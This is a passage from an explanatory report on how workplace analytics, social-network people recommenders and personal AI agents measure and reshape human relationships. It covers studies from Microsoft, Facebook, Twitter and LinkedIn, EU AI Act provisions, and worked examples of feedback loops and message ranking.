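The size of the study makes chance an unlikely explanation. A more serious worry is that working from home also changes how much contact is logged. Suppose an office worker logs 8 hours a week with her own group and 2 with other groups, and spends 3 more unlogged hours chatting with her own group in the corridor. Other groups make up 2/10 of her logged time, or 20%. If the corridor chat moves to video calls, that share falls by nearly a quarter, to 2/13, or 15%, though she is talking to the same people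 for the same time. Nothing shows that this happened at Microsoft, and it doesn't easily explain why people added fewer new collaborators.

Yang and colleagues could learn how contact had changed across the company without telling any manager who had stopped talking to whom.

### Productivity Score

Another Microsoft product did give employers information about named workers. Productivity Score, which Microsoft announced in April 2020, rated how fully an organisation had adopted the company's office software. During a trial period, it also listed users by name with their actions over 28 days.

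The privacy researcher Wolfie Christl objected on 24 November in a tweet that OnMSFT's *Microsoft makes privacy changes to its Productivity Score software as concerns arise* reproduces. He pointed out that managers could see on how many days a particular employee had sent email, used chat or mentioned colleagues in messages. Neowin's *Microsoft is changing its Productivity Score in response to privacy concerns* quotes him calling the product a "full-fledged workplace surveillance tool".

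Microsoft (2020) gave way a week later. It removed the names and promised to report the five measures of communication and teamwork only for the whole organisation. It also promised to redesign the screens, because it thought people had misunderstood the product, which it said "was never designed to score individual users". That was accurate in the sense that the score, from 0 to 800, was for the whole organisation. But a manager who could see that one named worker sent email on 19 days and another on 6 could still compare them.

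Productivity Score recorded how often people used each tool and did not try to judge who was close to whom. Critics objected to employers having records on named workers, and that objection would have applied at least as strongly to a list of each worker's closest relationships.

### Badges and sales software

Message logs leave out in-person conversation, which sociometric badges can detect. CBS News reported on a badge from Humanyze, a Boston company, that contained Bluetooth, infrared, a motion sensor and two microphones. The company's chief executive, Ben Waber, said the microphones registered whether colleagues were talking but didn't record their words.

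Waber defended the badges in CBS News, saying that people chose whether to take part and that only they saw their own data. Managers saw charts of groups, which showed, for instance, whether the sales team was working with the engineers. He told MEL Magazine that more than 90% of staff had taken part in every rollout, because the badge helped them improve. That may be so, but some might also have taken part because it would be awkward to be the only person in the office without a badge.

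In the same MEL article, Waber described ticket sellers at the Sacramento Kings, a basketball team. From how active each seller was and how they talked, Humanyze could predict "very, very accurately" how much that person would sell in a night. This is compatible with his promise if Humanyze never shows the predictions to the employer, but whether the employer sees them depends on Humanyze's policy. In *Keeping Employee Privacy at the Core of What We Do*, Humanyze announced plans for an ethics committee with outside members to advise on how customers use the data.

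Employers can also measure their staff's relationships with people outside the company, using sales software from vendors such as Affinity and Introhive. The software uses staff email and calendars to score "relationship strength", so that colleagues can see who might make an introduction. This treats every such relationship as what Aristotle called a friendship of use, one valued for the benefit it brings.

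Suppose a law firm wants a company as a client, and the firm's software ranks one of its lawyers as closest to the company's finance director. The score might come from 60 emails about an unpaid invoice. Or the two might be old friends, and the lawyer might not want to use the friendship to win business. Either way, the finance director has no say and probably doesn't know the score exists.

### Hiding individuals in groups

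Microsoft now sells Viva Insights, which analyses communication at work and begins with 13 months of data, according to Microsoft's *Advanced insights FAQ*. It protects employees' privacy mainly by giving managers figures about groups. Microsoft tells employers to set a minimum group size of at least five, according to its *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*.

A minimum group size isn't enough on its own. Suppose a team of six averages 10 hours of evening work a month. One person leaves, and the same report for the remaining five shows an average of 8. The six worked 60 hours and the five worked 40, so the person who left worked 20.

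Microsoft also uses differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to the figures. It guarantees that, for any possible result,

P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data),

and the same with the two sides swapped. The designers choose ε. If it is 0.1, including one person's data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely, so a manager can't learn much about that person by comparing reports. Microsoft goes further and promises that managers can "never" identify individuals from these metrics. The mathematics limits what a report adds to a manager's knowledge, but a manager who sees high evening hours for a team of five may already know who sends messages at midnight.

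Supporters also argue that the data can help people who are struggling. NPI's *Microsoft Viva Insights* quotes Microsoft's aim of showing managers how after-hours work, too many meetings or too little time to concentrate might lead to burnout. But the group averages that protect employees also hide which person is overloaded, so Viva Insights sends personal figures only to the person concerned. That makes sense for overload, because someone who learns that they spend 25 hours a week in meetings can decline a few. It helps less with isolation, because a new starter whom nobody talks to probably knows that already and needs somebody else to notice.

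Grouped data work well for questions about the organisation. Microsoft's *Measuring change* describes using network data after a reorganisation to see whether teams were working with their new neighbours. One team had become much better connected, as the planners had intended.

### Assistants that infer skills and working ties

The newest systems put such inferences into the assistant a worker uses every day. Microsoft's People Skills, launched in 2025, infers people's skills from their roles and work activity. Workers can confirm, reject or add skills, and search for colleagues who have the skills they need.

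According to Microsoft's *AI transparency in People Skills*, managers can see data on individual team members, including skills that only the software has suggested. Microsoft says it didn't design the service for performance management or decisions about pay and promotion. But it lets employers decide how to use the data, and a manager who has seen someone's profile is unlikely to forget it when choosing whom to promote.

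Microsoft admits that the software can misread a person's role or activity, and says it aims "for the system to be accurate in aggregate". That is a much weaker standard than being right about each person. Suppose 20 people in a company know the programming language Python. The software labels 20 people as knowing it, but only 10 of them do. The company's total is right, even though half of the labels are wrong and 10 people who know Python get no credit.

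According to Microsoft's *People Skills*, the company monitors quality by measuring how often users confirm or reject suggestions. This should catch some errors, but workers have little reason to reject flattering ones. The service also blocks skills that Microsoft or the employer has marked as sensitive.

In early 2026 Microsoft let employers extend the service to many more staff by including those with its E3 and E5 business licences. Topedia's *AI skill inferencing in People Skills expands to Microsoft 365 E3/E5 users* (2026) reports that inference is on by default for licensed users unless they opt out. Administrators can require people to opt in instead, or turn the feature off. Under the default setting, someone who ignores the settings page gets an inferred profile, whereas Humanyze had to give each person a badge.

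Work IQ comes closer to judging relationships. Helm (2026), in *Work IQ Models Work for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, describes it as a service that analyses an organisation's data for work patterns and relationships. It supplies context to Microsoft's Copilot assistant and other agents. Microsoft's *Work IQ* lists "collaboration frequency" and "communication velocity" among the things the service helps agents understand. If a user asks Copilot to prepare for a meeting, it can draw on past dealings with the same people.

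Microsoft introduced Work IQ among its own staff without a formal rollout or an event to explain it. The company reports that Copilot's answers became more relevant and users more satisfied, but it gives no figures, and no error rate for the working relationships that Work IQ infers. The reported improvement is some evidence that the context is useful, but it doesn't show that Work IQ can distinguish a trusted colleague from one who just sends a lot of email.

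### Missing work and changed behaviour

Some people's work leaves few digital records. A technician who spends the day beside colleagues at a bench may send three emails, while a project coordinator sends fifty. Yang and colleagues found that remote work increased email and instant messages, which suggests that the same worker could look more active in message logs after starting to work from home. A manager who compared remote and office workers by message counts would put office workers at a disadvantage because they talk to each other in person.

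Analysts can correct some of this. Dividing by days worked keeps a part-time worker from looking withdrawn, and Leonardi and Contractor suggest leaving out the months an employee spent on maternity leave. They also consider logs less biased than surveys, because people answering a survey may list the contacts they think they should have. That criticism is fair, but a survey at least lets the technician mention the people at the bench.

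A measure can also lose its meaning once workers know about it. If Ben, whose constraint is 0.93, started exchanging messages with someone in another department as often as with each of his three colleagues, his constraint would fall to 0.58 (3 × (1/4 + 1/6)² + (1/4)²). He would look much more like a broker, even if the messages had nothing to do with work. None of the studies above measured how often people change their behavior to improve their scores. Yang and colleagues studied a sudden change for research, so their results are probably less vulnerable to this problem. The risk is greater when a manager uses the number to choose whom to promote.

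### Workplace rules

Leonardi and Contractor note that most employment contracts let companies monitor activity on their own systems. The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to recruit workers, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour. *Article 26* of the Act requires employers who use such systems to provide competent human oversight, keep logs for at least six months, and inform affected workers and their representatives.

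These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Since February 2025, however, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as voice, except for medical or safety reasons. That ban would matter for a badge with microphones if its software tried to detect mood.

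The European Commission has published guidelines with examples of how it would classify particular AI systems. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, describes them as a draft in *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so they may change.

| Example | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| A law firm scores associates on billing, speed and responsiveness to email, then allocates work by score | High-risk |
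| A scheduler gives the best shifts to workers with the highest ratings | High-risk |
| A tool compiles attendance records for managers without scoring anyone | Exempt, as a preparatory task |
| A training tool gives feedback only to the employee | Not high-risk |
| A tool suggests changes to a CV and shows them only to the candidate | Not high-risk |

By the same reasoning, a brokerage score that helped decide promotions would probably be high-risk, while a chart of contact between departments might not be. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, adds that the exemption for lower-risk tools doesn't cover systems that profile people, for instance by scoring their behaviour.

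Employers may have to consult staff sooner than December 2027. The European Commission's *Recital 92* confirms that the Act preserves existing duties to inform and consult workers, and member states can protect workers further. General data protection law also applies. Microsoft leaves each employer to meet the requirements of its own works council, a body that represents staff.

### When the agent works for the worker

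An ordinary employee's personal agent has no power to promote or dismiss her colleagues. If it infers that she hasn't spoken to the design team since March, she can be the only person who finds out. Viva Insights shows personal figures just to the employee they describe, and the Commission's draft is more lenient towards tools that report only to the worker or candidate.

The measurement problems are almost the same for a personal agent. So is the lack of consent, since her colleagues have no more say in how the agent rates them than the finance director had in the law firm's rankings. Grouping people's data can't protect them either, because a contact record is designed to describe one person.

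If the user is a manager, her agent might keep a page on each of the six people she supervises, noting who replies slowly and who seems resentful. This would be people analytics without a minimum group size or an opt-out, and her employer might not know about it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text of the AI Act, which exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity". Assessing staff doesn't fit that description. But the Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, and the maker of a general assistant may not have intended it for appraisals.

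An assistant that the employer supplies serves both the employer and the employee. Suppose the invented user's company gives her Copilot with Work IQ. From her 400 messages and calls with her manager, the assistant would correctly identify the manager as a frequent collaborator, and it could use this to find the decisions they made last month. Work IQ can use only information that the user, or an agent acting for her, already has permission to see, so it can't open her manager's private files. But this rule doesn't settle who may ask about her. Her manager has legitimate access to many of the same messages and could ask a similar assistant who on the team works most closely with finance, or who has gone quiet.

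She also has less control than she would over her own agent. The employer chooses the default settings and decides which other agents can connect. What the assistant has learned about her working relationships will probably not go with her to her next job. If she asks it to help her write a complaint about her manager, the request and the draft will be on her employer's system.

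## How do systems that rank and recommend people change social networks?

Social media companies act automatically on their estimates of users' relationships, whereas an employer's chart of who talks to whom changes nothing until somebody acts on it. The companies' software suggests new friends and chooses whose posts to show first, and people may then talk more to those they see. The next time the companies measure relationships, their data will include some that the software helped to create.

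### Google Buzz

Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, in February 2010. New users needed people to follow. Google automatically created public circles of friends from each user's most frequent Gmail contacts, according to AP's *Privacy group files FTC complaint on Google Buzz* (2010).

Google had assumed that people would want to follow whoever they emailed most. Thousands of users complained. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lists ex-spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors among the contacts they were worried about. Users surely didn't want to follow some of these people, but the lists could do harm even where Google had guessed well. *Consumer Cases*, from EPIC, the privacy group that took the matter to the FTC, points out that anyone who saw a new user's list knew whom that user emailed most often. An accurate list could therefore reveal a psychotherapist's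 patients.

Within days, Google switched to suggesting contacts instead of adding them automatically. EPIC objected that the suggestions still came from people's most frequent contacts.

The FTC's complaint was mainly about what Google had told its users. On launch day, Gmail showed them two buttons, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". The FTC alleged that Google enrolled some users who clicked the second button in parts of Buzz anyway. It also alleged that Google didn't properly tell users who clicked the first button that their most frequent contacts would become public by default.

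Google agreed to settle in March 2011 without admitting it had broken the law, and the FTC finalised the settlement that October. Google had to stop misrepresenting how it protected privacy, run a comprehensive privacy programme, and have an independent audit every two years for 20 years. It also had to get users' consent before changing a product to share their information in ways that broke its earlier promises, but the terms did not stop it from working out who was close to whom.

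### How a people recommender chooses

A people recommender suggests whom to contact, follow or befriend. Buzz relied on how often people wrote to each other, while later systems combine many signals. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* describes one such system. It first gathers candidates, such as friends of the user's friends and members of the same groups. It then scores each candidate by how likely the user is to engage with them, puts the highest scores first, and removes profiles that may break Facebook's rules.

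Friends of friends make good suggestions because they often know each other already. Systems also commonly suggest similar people, since people tend to befriend others who share their interests or opinions. In *Who Should I Follow?*, Brzozowski and Romero tested several methods on real users and found that some patterns of shared contacts worked significantly better than similarity or past behaviour.

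Facebook also predicts whether the other person would accept a request. A simplified score would be

score = P(user sends a request) × P(other person accepts it).

Suppose the user has a 50% chance of sending a request to a famous singer, who would accept 1% of the time, and a 20% chance of sending one to a former classmate, who would accept 60% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives scores of 0.005 for the singer and 0.12 for the classmate, so the system ranks the classmate first. LinkedIn adds a prediction of how much two people would interact once connected.

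Some of the signals have little to do with the user's own actions. To decide whom to suggest, Facebook considers whether a person has uploaded the user's contact details, and it estimates how strong that person's ties are to their own current and former friends.

These systems create many social ties. In *WTF*, Twitter engineers Gupta, Goel and colleagues credit the company's "Who to Follow" feature with millions of new connections a day.

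### The feedback loop

Several of Meta's signals, such as how often people open a profile when Facebook suggests it, depend on earlier suggestions. This creates a feedback loop in which a suggestion leads to contact, the contact raises a score, and the higher score brings more suggestions.

A personal agent could create a similar loop among people its user already knows. Suppose an agent reminds its user each week to write to a friend. Without reminders, she exchanges five messages a week with Dana and five with Eli, and a reminder adds two. Each week, the agent halves each friend's score and then adds that week's messages, much as Interactions Rank gives older emails less weight. Dana's score starts at 10.2 and Eli's at 10.0, because Dana happened to send an extra message a few weeks ago.

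The table compares two rules. Under the first, whoever has the higher score gets the reminder. Under the second, the agent divides the reminders in proportion to the scores, so the figures are averages.

| Week | Dana, leader gets all | Eli, leader gets all | Dana, proportional | Eli, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
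| 4 | 13.8 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Under the first rule, Dana gets every reminder and 40% more contact than Eli because of one old message. The user didn't prefer Dana, but an agent that looked only at the record in week 8 would conclude that she did. Under the second rule, the gap closes. The feedback loop in this example produces a favourite only because the first rule gives every reminder to the person in the lead, so a feedback loop doesn't have to produce one.

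The designers could also exclude the messages that a reminder prompted. Both scores would then settle at 10, and who was ahead in a given week would depend on ordinary variation. With those messages included, Eli would need more than four extra messages in one week to overtake Dana. But it is hard to know which messages to exclude, since the user might have written some of them without a reminder.

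Neither rule would bring up the invented user's old friend, whose score is practically zero after 14 months of silence.

Real recommenders react to changes in behaviour that they helped to cause. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 of the videos shown to each user. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15%, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks because the recommender adapted. These results may not apply to systems that recommend people, because a person can decline an invitation and a video can't.

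### Twitter and people who were already popular

Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" on 30 July 2010 and gave it to everyone within about a week. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared the four weeks before with the four weeks after. New follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day, a 22% increase by their calculation. People with up to 10,000 followers gained new followers roughly 15% faster than before, while those with at least 100,000 gained them about 50% faster.

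The obvious explanation is that Twitter favoured celebrities. Su and colleagues found something less obvious. They modelled the recommender as a random walk of two steps, from the user to someone the user follows, and then to someone whom that person follows. In a random network, the chance that the walk ends at person *j* is approximately

P(*j*) ≈ *d_j* / *E*,

where *d_j* is the number of followers *j* has and *E* is the number of follow links in the whole network. Someone with 1,000 followers gets ten times as many suggestions as someone with 100, but both get the same number per follower. Twitter's later data roughly matched this, except that the most popular accounts got somewhat fewer suggestions per follower.

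Although the recommender treated accounts equally per follower, it sped up the growth of popular accounts more, because their audiences had been growing more slowly in percentage terms. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day and those with 100 to 1,000 by about 0.3%. Adding 0.05 percentage points to both rates would make the large accounts grow 50% faster and the small ones 17% faster, which is close to what happened. Users also accepted suggestions to follow the most popular accounts at more than three times the average rate.

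The network as a whole changed less. The share of new follows going to people with 10,000 followers or fewer fell from 75% to 71%, and the share of follows that the other person eventually returned fell from 38% to 36%.

This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group. But the jump was abrupt and Twitter launched no other major product at the time, so the recommender very probably caused most of it. It is less clear how much of the effect lasted, because some people would have found the same accounts later without help. Su (2018), in *Recommendation systems on social networks*, also describes a randomised experiment with "Who to Follow" and reports that the recommender "drastically influenced" the networks of individual users.

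### Facebook's two changes

Facebook introduced People You May Know on 26 March 2008. *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data* (Malik and Pfeffer, 2016) studied its effect on users in New Orleans, using friendship data that other researchers had collected. The paper used regression discontinuity, which fits one curve to the daily figures before the launch and another to those after, then measures the jump between the two curves on launch day.

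Before the launch, users were adding an average of 314 friendships a day. Malik and Pfeffer estimated that this jumped by 201 to 319 a day after the launch, or about 64% to 102%, depending on how much they smoothed the curves. Each new friendship also completed more triangles, which are groups of three people who are all friends with each other. Before the launch, each one completed about six. Afterwards it completed nearly four more, an increase of about 64%, as one would expect from a system that suggests friends of friends.

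The data covered only about half of the local network, and many friendships had no date. Still, the figures jumped on the day Facebook changed the feature, which is hard to explain unless the change caused the jump.

An earlier analysis of the same data, which Malik and Pfeffer summarise, is more favourable to the feature. It found that users could have made about 60% of the additional ties more than six months earlier. Many of these ties may have been with old classmates or neighbours whom nobody had thought to look up. If so, the feature was useful because it helped people find each other.

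The same result complicates the use of neighbourhood overlap, the share of contacts that two people have in common, to measure closeness. If Facebook suggests friends of friends and people accept, overlap partly reflects Facebook's design, not just how people form friendships. An agent that used mutual Facebook friends to judge who was close to its user would partly be relying on Facebook's earlier recommendations.

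In January 2018 Facebook also changed its main feed to favour posts from friends and family over posts from businesses and publishers, to encourage what it called meaningful interactions. But a user with 400 friends can't see everything they post, so the software must also choose which friends' posts to show. If it favours posts likely to get comments, a friend who posts rarely and gets few replies can drop out of sight, and then gets even fewer. Meta still lists a person's recent "meaningful social interactions" among the signals it uses to predict whether that person will accept a friend request.

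### LinkedIn and finding work

The strongest causal evidence comes from experiments at LinkedIn. Between 2015 and 2019, the company randomly gave more than 20 million members different versions of its People You May Know feature, some of which led members to form more weak ties and others fewer. Members made about 2 billion new connections during the experiments, and researchers from LinkedIn and several American universities compared how these connections affected members' chances of finding work.

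They measured the strength of a tie by the number of messages that two members exchanged after connecting and, separately, by their mutual contacts, using the same formula as neighbourhood overlap.

Randomisation mattered because people choose their own contacts. Someone who is looking for a job may add more acquaintances and also be more likely to move, even if the acquaintances do nothing. The researchers therefore compared members by the version they had received, which was a matter of chance. In its simplest form, the calculation is

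effect of one more weak tie = difference in job moves between two groups / difference in weak ties between them.

To illustrate with invented figures, if one version gave each member an average of 0.2 more weak ties and led to 0.0004 more job moves per member, each additional weak tie would produce 0.0004/0.2 = 0.002 job moves. The real analysis covered several versions at once and estimated the effects of weak and strong ties together.

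The experimental comparison found that weaker ties were more useful for finding jobs, although strong ties had seemed more useful in the raw data. When the researchers measured strength by mutual contacts, moderately weak ties helped most. A new contact was more likely to lead to a job as the number of mutual contacts rose to about ten, and less likely beyond that. When they measured strength by messages, the weakest ties helped most and the strongest least. Weak ties also led to more job applications in industries that rely heavily on software, while strong ties did better in less digital ones.

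Granovetter had no baseline for his claim about weak ties and jobs. The LinkedIn experiments provide one, and they also correct the claim by showing that a contact with hardly any connections to a member's world was less useful than one with a few. The researchers counted a job move when a member joined a company at least a year after a contact had worked there and at least a year after the two had connected. This doesn't show that the contact helped with any particular move. But the researchers assigned versions to members at random, so coincidental moves should be about equally common in every group. The members who saw the suggestions were slightly younger than others and more active in looking for work, and the results may not apply to people who never use LinkedIn.

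An agent that judged usefulness by closeness would therefore direct a job hunter to the wrong people. Ranking weaker ties first for every purpose wouldn't work either. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) used choice experiments with 19,923 Americans to estimate how much they valued their connections on different platforms. Stronger ties were more valuable on Facebook and Instagram, while weaker ties were more valuable on LinkedIn and X.

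New online ties may also reduce in-person socializing. *Socializing Alone* (Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) compared American counties by how much their Facebook users were connected to similar people. A dispute between Facebook and Google over user data, early in Facebook's expansion, had left lasting differences between counties, which allowed the researchers to estimate cause and effect. More connections between similar people led to more time on Facebook and fewer visits to bars, restaurants and live sports events. The study didn't test a recommender, but one that prefers similar people would add more ties of this kind. The result is a reason not to assume that more online contact means more contact overall.

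### Models of polarisation

Researchers can't rerun the same society with a different recommender, so they use simulations to study effects that take years to appear. These simulations show what could happen under the rules the researchers choose.

*Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) simulates people whose opinions and connections change together. The recommender favoured pairs with many mutual contacts, which produced tight groups with few outside links. Members of each group mostly influenced one another, so opinions polarised even though the recommender ignored them. In a plain-language account for the University of Amsterdam, the researchers suggest that small changes in how a system recommends people could have large effects on polarisation.

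A later model allows the designer to mix the two bases for a suggestion. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, give the probability that person *i* forms a tie with person *j* as

P_*ij* = ρ*H_ij* + (1 − ρ)*S_ij*.

*H* is high when two people have similar opinions, and *S* is high when they share many contacts. *H* has weight ρ and *S* has weight 1 − ρ, so if *H* is 0.10, *S* is 0.02 and ρ is 0.75, the probability is 0.075 + 0.005 = 0.08. After each round, people's opinions move towards a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions.

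Recommending people with similar opinions or shared contacts polarised the population once the recommender relied strongly enough on either kind of similarity. Similarity of opinion did so sooner and more sharply. But when the recommender relied heavily on opinions, adding a little weight for shared contacts kept the network connected and favoured moderate views. The effect of using shared contacts therefore depends on how much the system relies on them and what else it uses.

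The model probably exaggerates the recommender's power by assuming that everyone accepts the suggestion they receive and drops a randomly chosen contact to make room. In reality, people ignore most suggestions and rarely end a friendship at random, although dropping a contact does reflect people's limited time.

Other simulations vary the timing and the rules:

| Simulation | What the researchers varied | Result in the model |
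|---|---|---|
| *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) | How long friend-of-friend suggestions ran | Less inequality in number of contacts at first, more later; effects lasted after the suggestions stopped |
| *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) | When suggestions began | A later start left the network less clustered, and mattered more than the choice of algorithm |
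| *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) | Whether people linked to anyone who agreed with them or only to friends of friends | Links to friends of friends broke the network into many small pieces |
| *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) | Whether simulated users, played by language models, saw recommendations | More polarisation, but a smaller difference once all users saw equally many posts |

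The last result suggests that some of the polarisation occurs simply because recommendations make people see more of everything. Evidence from real platforms is also more mixed than the models' results. The review *Consensus or conflict?* finds no consistent relationship between recommenders and polarisation. It finds more evidence that recommenders change what people see than that they change what people think.

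### Who becomes less visible

Recommenders can also increase a small difference in attention between groups. *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018) describes research at Columbia University by Ana-Andreea Stoica and others, who collected data on 550,000 Instagram users in 2014. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on other men's photos as on women's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to do so on other women's photos as on men's.

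The researchers then ran two standard friend-of-friend recommendation algorithms on these data. Women made up 54% of the sample and 48% of the people with at least ten connections in the original data. The latter figure fell to 36% under one algorithm and 30% under the other. Neither algorithm used anyone's sex, but the pattern of likes and comments was already slightly uneven, and the friend-of-friend rule made it more so.

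This was a calculation on saved data from before Instagram made it easy to connect with friends of friends, so it doesn't show that Instagram itself reduced women's visibility by this much. But it shows that leaving a characteristic out of the data doesn't make a recommender neutral. A personal agent that learned from its user's replies could pick up a similar bias. If a manager answers men slightly faster than women, the agent might put the men's messages first, and the manager would then answer them even faster.

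### What carries over to a private agent

A personal agent has no public feed, an ordinary user has no followers to gain, and the agent deals mostly with people the user already knows. As long as the agent keeps its records private, there is therefore no close equivalent to the harm Buzz did by publishing a list or the advantage Twitter gave to celebrities. An agent that reminds its user about old acquaintances might even do some of the good that People You May Know did in New Orleans.

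But an agent that sorts messages does decide whose words its user sees. The closest evidence comes from Twitter's feed. According to *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, the ranking amplified posts from far-left accounts by 21.8% for the 51 far-left participants who followed them. It also reduced the visibility of right-leaning accounts by an estimated 11.2%, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The participants followed both kinds of account, and the ranking changed how much they saw from each without changing whom they followed.

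Small changes of this sort can add up when two people are writing to each other. Suppose each message has a probability *p* of getting an answer. The average number of messages in an exchange is then

1 / (1 − *p*).

If the probability *p* that a message gets an answer is 0.9, an exchange lasts ten messages on average. Now suppose that both people have agents, and each agent ranks one message in nine so low that it goes unanswered. The probability of an answer falls to 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, so hiding a ninth of the messages halves the average exchange to five. Either agent could then take the shorter exchanges as evidence that the friendship matters less. In practice, people would sometimes notice the silence and write again, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

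A more distinctive risk arises when millions of agents use the same rule. Suppose Rosa likes to phone and rarely writes, and any given ranking rule has a 10% chance of underrating people like her. If her 50 friends had agents with 50 independent rules, an average of five agents would underrate her, and the chance that more than half would do so is less than one in a billion. If all 50 agents used the same rule, the average would still be five, but there would be a 10% chance that every agent underrated her. Rosa could then lose touch with nearly everyone at once, with no way of knowing why.

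Companies can reduce this risk by letting agents learn from individual users, as Gmail's Priority Inbox did when it added personal corrections to its shared weights. Agents learn slowly about contacts who seldom write, because they have little data on them. Shared advice creates a similar problem. Muse already suggests ways to strengthen relationships. If it learned that one kind of prompt generally works well, many users' friends could start receiving nearly the same message on the same evening.

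The usual product test could miss these effects. A company typically gives a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. In simulations in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026), this kind of test captured a smaller share of a feature's full effect when the feature led people to add more friends. Launching the feature for everyone makes the whole network denser, which a test on scattered individuals can't reproduce. Putting clusters of friends into the same test group preserved most of the effect, but only if the new friendships stayed inside the clusters.

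A test of weekly reminders would have the same weakness, and would also tend to measure only users and not the friends they write to. It could show that users with reminders wrote to more friends and liked the feature. But Eli heard from one of those users less often because she was busy writing to Dana. Eli might not use the agent, and so would not be in either group.

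## What happens to a relationship when an agent acts on it?

Eli lost some of his friend's attention because of reminders he never saw. An agent can affect a relationship much more directly, by writing messages, holding them back or advising the user about the other person. As the agent does more, the user takes less part in the relationship and becomes less likely to notice a mistake. The most informative experiments are on drafting and advice. The cases for and against the other uses rely more on argument.

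### Ordering messages

An agent that ranks a user's messages saves her time and makes her less likely to miss something urgent. She can still scroll down to see every message. The main objection based on autonomy is that the ranking can shape the preferences it is supposed to reflect.

An agent that learns from replies observes only the product of two quantities:

reply rate = share of messages she sees × share of those she answers.

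Suppose the invented user answers 80% of the messages she sees, whether they come from her manager or her mother. The agent puts her manager's messages at the top, where she sees all of them, and her mother's further down, where she sees half. She then answers 80% of her manager's messages and 40% of her mother's. An agent that treated these reply rates as preferences would conclude that she cares half as much about her mother's messages as her manager's, although she ranks her mother second and her manager fourth.

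If the agent also records which messages she saw, it can correct the error by dividing 40% by one half, which gives 80% again. A change in the user herself is harder to deal with. She might get used to hearing less from her mother and start answering only 60% of the messages she sees. The corrected figure of 60% would be accurate, but the ranking would have helped cause the drop. The agent can't tell from the log what she would have done with a different order. To find out, it would have to shuffle the order occasionally and watch the results, which would mean experimenting on her relationship with her mother.

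Defenders of ranking can reply that every arrangement affects whom people grow attached to, including living next door to someone or sorting mail by newest first. That seems right, so influence alone is a poor reason to reject ranking. But it also means a company can't defend a ranking by saying it only reflects what the user wants. A list the user wrote before the agent started sorting would be better evidence of what she wants than her later replies, which the ranking may have influenced.

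### Reminding

A reminder leaves most of the work to the user. When the agent tells her it is an old friend's birthday, she decides whether to call, and if she does, the friend gets to talk to her. People have long relied on secretaries and relatives for reminders, and someone who arranges one because she knows she will forget already shows some care for her friend.

The friend may lose something, though, if remembering a birthday used to be evidence of caring. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

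P(close | greeting) = P(greeting | close) × P(close) / P(greeting).

Suppose half of the people someone knows are close friends, who remember the person's birthday 80% of the time, and the others remember it 20% of the time. A greeting then raises the probability that its sender is a close friend from 50% to 80%. If everyone has an agent, and 95% of the close friends and 90% of the others send a greeting as a result, a greeting raises that probability only to 51%. The person hears from 92.5% of these people, up from 50%, but a greeting is now almost no evidence that its sender cares.

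These figures are invented, and people would look for other evidence, such as a detail in the message that only a friend would know. But an agent with a contact record could supply that detail too.

Reminders also differ in whose purpose they serve. A user who asks for a reminder on the morning of a birthday has chosen both the aim and the method. TIME found that Muse learns which prompts get a user to act and at what time of day. A prompt timed for the hour when she is least likely to refuse partly bypasses her judgement, even if she enjoys the call that follows. The agent would avoid this problem by asking her once whether she wants reminders about her old friend.

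### Drafting

Smart replies are short answers that messaging apps suggest for a user to tap. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) tested how they affect both people in a conversation. The researchers had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue and randomly chose who could use smart replies. Participants couldn't see whether a message they received was a smart reply. Friendlier people might use smart replies more, so the researchers estimated the effect from the random assignment, much as the LinkedIn researchers did with weak ties.

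Access to smart replies increased the number of messages sent per minute by 10.2%. People rated partners who used more smart replies as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But when people *thought* their partner was using more smart replies, they rated the partner as less cooperative and more dominant, and felt less close to them. The correlation between suspicion and actual use was only 0.22, so actual use accounted for about 5% of the variation in suspicion. Someone who writes in a stiff or formulaic way could therefore be seen as less cooperative without having used AI.

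One explanation is that smart replies tend to be cheerful, and people like a cheerful partner as long as they don't wonder who wrote the messages. In a second experiment, each of 291 pairs received either Google's suggestions, positive suggestions, negative suggestions or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's or the positive ones did, which shows that whoever supplies the suggestions can influence a conversation's tone. But Google's suggestions didn't make conversations significantly more positive than having none, so the explanation is incomplete.

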